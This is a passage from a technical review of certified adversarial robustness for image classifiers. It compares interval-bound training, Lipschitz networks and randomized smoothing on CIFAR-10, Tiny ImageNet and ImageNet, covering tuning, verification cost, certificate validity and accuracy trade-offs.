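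After these changes, nearly every method beat its published certified accuracy, and the older methods often gained most. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer methods' lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.52 points in the published results to 0.15 points after retraining.

Mao and colleagues still reported results for one setting per method, usually one that favoured certified accuracy. If one method reaches 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy and another reaches 76% and 62%, neither is better overall, and a different setting might reverse which method leads on each measure. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves, called Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's curve if no other network trained with that method beats it on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other.

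Each method was searched three times at each radius, with different random seeds. Each search ran 100 trials, each training a CNN7 with one combination of settings, such as the learning rate, the strength of the attack and the weight on the verified loss. The first ten combinations were random. After that, an algorithm modelled how the settings affected clean and certified accuracy and picked the combination predicted to extend the trade-off curve between them most. To avoid wasting trials on extremes, the search targeted at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, with lower limits for the harder tasks.

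Kaulen and colleagues scored the trials with fast incomplete verifiers because complete verification of 300 networks would have taken far too long. They then merged the three curves, removed near-duplicates and ran a complete verifier on the remaining networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The quick scores are the main weakness of this design. Among the networks that received both scores, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.76, where 1 means the same order. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better networks. Chance also affects the results, because the search trained each combination only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant.

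The search showed that researchers had under-tuned the older methods in particular. The clearest case is CROWN-IBP, the 2020 method that gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy at 2/255. Its original version had 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy, and one of the retuned networks has 76.78% and 59.86%. The difference is larger for Mao and colleagues' version, which had 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found a network with the same certified accuracy and 77.69% clean accuracy.

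Much of this gain came from restoring the ordinary loss, which later researchers had dropped to train on the verified loss alone. Kaulen and colleagues list settings for three CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255, and in all three the ordinary loss still had more than half the total weight at the end of training.

All these searches used results on the test images to choose settings, which inflates the figures. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the training images to choose settings, the CIFAR-10 curves were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. The inflation may favour SABR and MTL-IBP most, because they have more settings to adjust than IBP.

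### How much of the progress is real?

If newer methods looked better only because they were better tuned, their lead should disappear when all methods are tuned equally well. The next table gives MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points of certified accuracy. The published IBP figures come from an improved 2021 version because the comparisons do not include the original 2018 results.

| Task | Published figures | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
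| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At small radii, most of the progress since IBP is real. In Kaulen and colleagues' results, clean accuracy also improved, by 9.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on Tiny ImageNet. The total improvement since 2018 is probably larger, because the retuned IBP networks also use the better initialisation and regularisation introduced in 2021.

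At 2/255, MTL-IBP's published lead over CROWN-IBP was 9.3 points of certified accuracy, but it shrinks to 3.7 when both methods are tuned equally. More than half of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP came from comparing well-tuned new networks with poorly tuned old ones.

The most recent gains also seem to depend on which baseline figures are used. Melis and colleagues report that their method, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all their benchmarks, but they mostly used Mao and colleagues' figures for the older methods. Compared with Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks, AD-CERT leads by 0.5 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255, and trails by 2.5 on Tiny ImageNet. AD-CERT might also improve with a search as large as Kaulen and colleagues', so these results don't show that it is the weaker method.

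Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP is smaller than the variation between training runs. The newer methods do improve clean accuracy somewhat. One MTL-IBP network has 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, compared with 50.98% and 35.35% for IBP. But above 60% clean accuracy, the best networks come from IBP and CROWN-IBP. IBP reaches 62.20% clean accuracy, with 28.33% certified.

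The best settings from the search suggest why progress stalled. SABR and MTL-IBP improve on IBP mainly by constraining the network less. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was trained with a weight of only 0.002 on the verified loss. At 8/255 the weight was 0.49, close to the search's maximum of 0.5, and SABR's best box size was at its maximum. The newer methods therefore certify most at large radii when they behave more like IBP. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found that networks constrained less by training had higher certified accuracy at small radii, but this relationship did not hold at large radii.

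The methods also fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six certified methods at ε = 0.3, and 452 of the 10,000 test digits could not be certified with any of them. If the failures were independent, we would expect about zero such digits. Some digits may simply be hard to certify, but all six methods rely on interval bounds, so they may share a weakness.

### Does certified training also make networks easier to fool?

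*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with four certified methods, including IBP and CROWN-IBP, using AutoAttack to attack all the networks. On CIFAR-10, even the best certified method trailed adversarial training by up to 25 points of clean accuracy and 15 points of accuracy under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The only exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ changes, where networks trained with the best certified method were harder to fool than adversarially trained ones.

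They also built an artificial task, telling points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one, to find out what widens the gap. The gap grew with the perturbation radius and as the spheres moved closer together. They attribute this to the over-approximation, which can cross the true boundary between the classes even when the allowed perturbations do not, so training penalises the network for errors that no attacker could cause. These experiments used ℓ2 perturbations and one certified method, but the explanation fits the large loss of clean accuracy at 8/255.

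All four certified methods predate SABR, and newer ones have narrowed the gap considerably. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 72.41% accuracy under attack for adversarial training and 56.10% for IBP, while AD-CERT reached 68.39%. At 8/255, AD-CERT slightly beats standard adversarial training with PGD, a multi-step attack, but it does not beat EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training that reaches 42.48% accuracy under attack and 78.95% clean accuracy.

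De Palma and colleagues asked whether certified training could do better when tuned for accuracy under attack instead of for proofs. They trained CNN7 on a long schedule and compared certified training with adversarial training that used ten attack steps per image. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | IBP | Ten-step adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
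| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.43 | 40.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.72 | 21.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 16.73 | 15.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 3.78 | 6.15 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of pictures with 100 classes. The difference at 16/255 is within the margin of error, so IBP clearly wins only at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, a radius at which neither network is of much use. Certified training also helped when the attack used in training was weak. At 24/255, networks trained with a fast one-step attack learned to resist almost nothing except that attack, and their average AutoAttack accuracy was 0.23%. Adding a verified loss prevented this collapse.

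This qualifies the conclusion of De Bartolomeis and colleagues. Certified training does not always make networks easier to fool, and De Palma and colleagues point out that an appendix to the 2023 paper already contains some counterexamples, although the training schedules there differed between methods. But at the usual radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the best adversarial training still gives higher accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures.

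### What the proofs cost in computing time

The certified accuracies at 2/255 also depend on a lot of computation after training. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying ten MTL-IBP networks at this radius, more than five days per network on one high-end graphics processor. The search that trained 300 networks to find those ten took only 237 hours. The 100-second limit reduced verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR.

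At small radii, the effort spent on verification makes a large difference. For the originally published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, the quick CROWN method certified 51.35% of the test pictures and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255 the two figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so CROWN alone certified nearly all the pictures that the complete verifier did. Adversarially trained networks are even harder to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares CC-DIST's certified accuracy with that of its teachers on only the first 500 test pictures of each dataset, because complete verification of the teachers took so much computation.

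Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

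## How far have Lipschitz networks closed the gap?

A Lipschitz network needs no separate verifier because its layers limit how much the scores can change when the input changes. A single run gives both a label and a radius within which that label cannot change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a Lipschitz network with 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 6.8 points below the record for ordinary networks. On ImageNet the gap is still 34 points, and both figures are for a small ℓ2 radius.

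### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes. F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If an attacker changes the input by ε, the scores move by a vector of length at most Lε. The most damaging move lowers the top score and raises the second by the same amount, leaving the others alone. Each of the two then changes by Lε/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2 · Lε. The label is safe while that is less than the margin, which gives

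guaranteed radius = (top score − second score) / (L√2).

Suppose L = 1 and the network scores a picture 0.9 for "ship" and 0.5 for "lorry". The margin is 0.4 and the radius is 0.4/1.41 = 0.28. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually test at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.20, so this picture is certified. If "lorry" had scored 0.8, the label would still be right, but the radius would be 0.07, too small to certify the picture.

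A large margin guarantees little robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is also large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, so its margin can fall by at most 1.41 per unit of distance. A margin of only 0.34 therefore gives it a certified radius of 0.24.

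### Building the limit into the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. An affine layer's constant is the most its weight matrix can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. In an ordinary network, the product is usually far too large to be useful. For example, twenty layers that can each double a vector's length give a bound of about a million. The true constant may be much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

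Researchers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product of these constants remains a tight bound for the whole network. There are three main ways to construct orthogonal matrices.

One method adds a penalty such as (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal, but the other loss terms push W away from orthogonality. The weights therefore end up near-orthogonal at best, and the Lipschitz constant L still has to be computed after training.

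Parameterisation keeps a layer's weights orthogonal throughout training. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a formula converts θ into orthogonal weights, for example W = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2×2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains one free number, a, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle a, whatever training does to θ. Cayley layers instead use (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ, which requires inverting a matrix. Both methods apply their formula in every layer at every training step, so large networks take a lot of computation to train.

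LipNeXt optimises over orthogonal matrices. Its weights start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix. The exact update needs a matrix exponential, exp(A), but the steps in a large network are so small that Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 instead, adding further terms for larger steps. This approximation leaves small errors, so after each pass through the training data they reset every weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

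The method works on square matrices but not on convolutions, the sliding filters in most image networks. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel filter, applied with wrap-around at the picture's edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. This takes so little computation that a version with a billion parameters needs 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight graphics processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a convolutional Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters.

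### Why wide margins cost clean accuracy

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant L need not change its predictions, because dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that predicts the same labels. The margins of the rescaled network may be tiny, however, and the loss of clean accuracy comes mainly from training for wide margins.

GloRo, a training method from 2021, adds an extra class meaning "not certified", whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 · Lε. This class gets the highest score whenever the margin is too small for the required radius, and training then counts the prediction as an error, even if the label was right. The network therefore has to keep its class boundaries away from the training images, which rules out boundaries that depend on faint detail.

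Faint detail in images is very informative. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) removed from the CIFAR-10 pictures the 512 patterns that account for most of the variation between them. This left about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. They also built a 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one training loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 with another, so it could classify well, but not while also keeping wide margins.

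Many Lipschitz networks are trained with a loss that has two adjustable settings, an offset that the correct class must overcome and a temperature that divides the scores. A higher temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii but reduces clean accuracy. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out that changing the temperature during training is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant L. They adjust L after each pass through the data until the network's confidence matches how often it is right. This gives a principled default, but users with other priorities still have to choose their own balance between clean and certified accuracy.

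How much clean accuracy a network trades for robustness can affect its certified accuracy more than years of progress. AOL, a network from 2022, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 108/255, while a LipNeXt network from 2026 trained on the same data certifies 43.3%. But AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

Some of the margin is also wasted. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that many test images had certified radii well beyond the target. BRONet's loss reduces the pressure to widen margins that are already wide enough, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

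### The CIFAR-10 record since 2021

The table shows how the record at 36/255 rose, using figures that Hu and colleagues collected. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. "Generated images" means the network also trained on images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
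| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | no | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
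| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

In five years, clean accuracy rose by 18.1 points and certified accuracy by 20.3. Better orthogonal layers seem to explain little of this. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet and compared its layers with older ones. With generated images and networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, seven kinds of layer gave between 76.4% and 78.3% certified accuracy. The Cayley layers from 2021 reached 77.7%, 0.6 points below BRONet's. Most of the rise from 61.4% must therefore have come from the rest of the network, the training and the data.

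In the most recent progress shown in the table, from BRONet without generated images to the largest LipNeXt, clean and certified accuracy each rose by 11.1 points.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LipNeXt's architecture, at about the same size | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| More parameters (64 to 512 million) | +8.0 | +4.5 |
| Generated images | +3.2 | +6.0 |

This understates the architecture's importance, because its main benefit is making larger networks practical. The effects of network size and training data also depend on each other. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without using generated images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, because the network overfitted the 50,000 training images.

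### ImageNet and the returns on size

Progress on ImageNet has relied more heavily on size. The next table again uses a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
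| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within 0.5 points of LipNeXt while using less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points.

The improvement is clearer at radius 1, which is about seven times 36/255. LiResNet had 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1, and a LipNeXt network trained for that radius has 41.0% and 22.4%. LipNeXt still loses 16 points of clean accuracy when the guarantee is extended from 36/255 to 1.

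To find out how best to use extra parameters, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different shapes on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each row of the table roughly doubles the number of parameters. The cells give clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radius 1, in per cent.

| Parameters | 32 layers, increasing width | Width 2,048, increasing depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 million | 40.5 / 22.9 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
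| 128 million | 43.5 / 24.5 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | 45.8 / 26.2 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | 48.5 / 28.2 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 51.7 / 30.0 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Adding depth stops helping at about 64 layers, but adding width still raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points with each doubling of parameters. Among five networks with a billion parameters each, the one with 32 layers did best.

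On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. At that rate, matching the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network would take about 30 more doublings, so size alone is very unlikely to close the gap. Training on generated images may also help, since it raised BRONet's clean and certified accuracy by about 3 points each.

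### How much does more data help?

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. On MNIST, where certified accuracy was already near its ceiling, the gains from more data shrank.

They also checked whether the networks were too small. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without the usual random cropping and flipping, and with a loss that required very wide margins, achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on its training pictures, even at radius 1, but did much worse on new ones. So with 50,000 training pictures, the main difficulty is learning robust rules that carry over to new pictures.

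Because real images are limited, Altstidl and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Generated images made up 70% of each training pass. The largest LOT network's clean accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.42%, and its certified accuracy rose from 64.39% to 69.05%. The networks that had overfitted most tended to gain most, which suggests that the generated images help mainly by reducing overfitting.

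Once overfitting was gone, adding more images barely changed certified accuracy. In one series with the largest LOT network, certified accuracy was 64.35% with no generated images, 68.70% with one million, 68.40% with five million and 68.54% with ten million. The first million made the dataset 21 times larger. At 5 points per doubling, that would have added over 20 points, but it added only 4.35. Perhaps images generated from the same 50,000 photographs contain much less new information than real ones would. But Prach and Lampert found that their trend continued when they added generated images, so the two studies do not fully agree.

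Adversarial training keeps benefiting from more generated images after Lipschitz networks plateau. Altstidl and colleagues cite earlier work in which increasing the number of generated images from one million to 100 million added about 2.5 points of empirical robust accuracy. The plateau for Lipschitz networks may also depend on the architecture, since doubling LipNeXt's size with generated data added 2.5 points of certified accuracy. When Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to the method behind MTL-IBP, which trains with interval bounds, its results became much worse.

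### A small radius in a different norm

LipNeXt and AD-CERT, the best interval-based method at ℓ∞ 8/255, give very different guarantees, so their certified accuracies of 81.7% and 35.84% are not directly comparable. LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each colour value by only 0.65 steps out of 255, whereas AD-CERT's ℓ∞ radius allows every value to shift by 8.

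Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the ℓ2 radius grows. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 68.6% of CIFAR-10 at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

Lipschitz networks also exist for the ℓ∞ norm, which allows a fairer comparison. At 8/255, the SortNet architecture reaches 53.38% clean and 39.72% certified accuracy without generated images. Its certified accuracy is about 4 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is nearly the same. Generated images raise SortNet's figures to 54.75% and 41.78%. Lipschitz networks are therefore better than interval-trained ones at this radius too, but their clean accuracy is still about 45 points below that of the best ordinary network. Much of the apparent progress in closing the gap on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the smaller radius.

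### When the certificate is wrong

The guarantee holds only if L is at least as large as the network's true constant. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the published code for GloRo could compute an L that was far too low. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the network still gave the same answers. But the code added a tiny constant when rescaling vectors, to avoid dividing by zero, and this caused the underestimate when the weights were very small.

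As a result, it reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, about five times the usual radius for MNIST. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits. To exploit the fault, an attacker has to choose the network's weights, for example by publishing a model that others download.

Even with corrected code, GloRo can overstate the certified radius. It uses power iteration to estimate how much each matrix can stretch a vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches from above, and wrote a certifier whose code they proved correct. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141, 0.22 percentage points less than the unverified code. The main drawback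 was computing time, as the bounds for that one network took 19 hours.

The proof still assumed exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for test images whose certificates fail because of rounding, and found none at the usual radii on three normally trained networks. But when Murray modified a CIFAR-10 network by adding huge constants that would cancel in exact arithmetic, at least 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

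Accounting for rounding in a certificate can greatly reduce certified accuracy. With standard 32-bit numbers, Murray's method lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% with extra measurements before deployment. On the five other networks tested, the loss was at most 3.6 percentage points. There was no loss with 64-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers the method could not certify any input.

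This matters for LipNeXt because Hu and colleagues train it with bfloat16, a 16-bit format even coarser than the one Murray tested. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, not just in the final check. Murray's method fails when a layer's number of inputs multiplied by the relative rounding error reaches 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs in bfloat16, the product is 16. This does not show that LipNeXt's certificates are false. Someone could bound the finished weights from above and run the network at higher precision, though the certified accuracy might then be somewhat lower than the published figures.

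## What does randomized smoothing cost in accuracy and computation?

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, whereas interval bounds and Lipschitz layers constrain it, so the network can be very large. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It certifies more than twice as many ImageNet pictures at ℓ2 radius 1 as LipNeXt does. However, it lowers clean accuracy, requires running the network thousands of times for each certificate and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

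### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. For a network f, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + δ) = c) is largest, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

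1. Classify about 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 10,000 or 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, return the label and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error. If the true probabilities of the top two classes are p₁ and p₂, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is

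R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, most researchers treat all the other classes as one, so that p₂ is at most 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate gets 90,300 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound p is then about 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

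Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the classifier that, starting from a vote share of p at x, loses votes fastest as an attacker moves the picture. Its class boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. After a move of length r, its vote share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half at r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of 0.32 lowers the share from 90% to 74%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The real network might behave like this worst case, so the vote share alone cannot justify a larger radius.

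*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class shortcut gives no certificate when the top class has a probability of one half or less, even if the runner-up is much less likely. For example, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.18.

### What more noise buys

For a given vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes and its votes are more divided. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy pictures, from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

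| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture typically has a Euclidean length of about 28, which is 43 times the radius of 0.64. Noise can also make the smoothed classifier stop predicting a class that occupies only a small region of the input space, because most noisy copies land outside that region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyzes such regions and finds that the certified radius of a point inside one first grows with σ and then shrinks to zero.

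The zeros in the table come from a cap that sampling puts on the radius. Even if all N votes agree, the true probability may be slightly below 1. The lowest probability compatible with N unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, so at σ = 0.25 no picture can have a certified radius above 0.95. A million votes would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ, so a much larger radius requires more noise.

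### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers rank smoothed classifiers by average certified radius, counting the radius as 0 for any picture the classifier gets wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that this rewards classifiers for doing well on easy pictures, because the radius grows steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. At σ = 1, raising an easy picture's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to its radius. A hard picture's share has to rise from 0.5 to 0.76 for the same increase in radius.

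Suppose a test set has two equally common classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets a certified radius of 3.8σ on half the pictures and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.9σ. A classifier that labels every picture correctly with 90% of the votes averages only 1.28σ.

The average certified radius seems to have shaped training methods. At σ = 0.25, five newer methods raised it from 0.486 to between 0.529 and 0.562, but lowered clean accuracy from 81.3% to between 73.4% and 78.7%. Sun and colleagues then dropped the hard images from training, concentrated on the easy ones, and reached 0.564, the highest average. They accept that the newer methods made real progress at larger radii, but recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius instead of the average.

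That figure should also be reported with clean accuracy, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends. At radius 2, even a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would score higher than the 6.0% in the table.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Networks trained on clear images do badly on noisy ones, so the early methods trained a network specifically for smoothing. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a pretrained diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. They rescaled each noisy copy to match a noise level the model was trained on, ran one denoising step and classified the result. One step worked better than the usual gradual process, probably because each further step adds a little new noise and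 destroys information about the original.

With this method, the same classifier can run with and without smoothing, which allows a close comparison. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 88.6% without smoothing, 82.8% with smoothing at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. The loss is therefore about 6 points for a guarantee at radius 0.5 and 29 points for one at radius 2.

Two later papers address different weaknesses of this method. The denoiser misjudges the noise, so the classifier sees slightly wrong pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that makes these errors especially damaging and trains the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate denoiser. It trains a single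 network to give similar internal representations to more and less noisy versions of the same picture, and then to classify the pictures.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level σ separately for each picture. A first vote sets σ and certifies that nearby pictures would get the same value. A second vote classifies the picture at that noise level, and the final radius is the smaller of the two votes' certified radii.

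The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with clean accuracy at the same noise level in brackets. Lei and colleagues report clean accuracy only for their best noise level, where it is 77.4%.

| Source | Noisy copies per certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) |
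| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) |
| Lei and colleagues | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 56 (79) | 40 (68) |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 × 10,000 | 60.6 (74.0) | 48.0 (74.0) | 33.6 (74.0) | 17.0 (74.0) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy in every column, but they tested only 100 pictures, so the 64% at radius 1 has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. On the same pictures, a fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method certified 59%, a difference of five pictures. Lei and colleagues used 500 pictures, and Carlini and colleagues used 1,000.

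Choosing σ for each image is a compromise on ImageNet. In Sun, Mao and Vechev's tests, their method of doing this certified 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. Carlini and colleagues' method, with σ fixed at 0.5, certified 52.4% at radius 1 and none at radius 2.

The CIFAR-10 figures follow the same format. The best clean accuracy that Lei and colleagues report is 83.6%.

| Source | Noisy copies per certificate | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
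| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 100,000 | 79.3 (91.2) | 65.5 (91.2) | 48.7 (87.3) | 35.5 (81.5) |
| Lei and colleagues | 100,000 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 69.6 (75.2) | 62.8 (75.2) | 54.6 (75.2) | 46.6 (75.2) |

The 2022 method still leads at small radii, probably because its classifier is a large vision transformer pretrained on many more photographs. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller network.

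### Smoothing against Lipschitz networks

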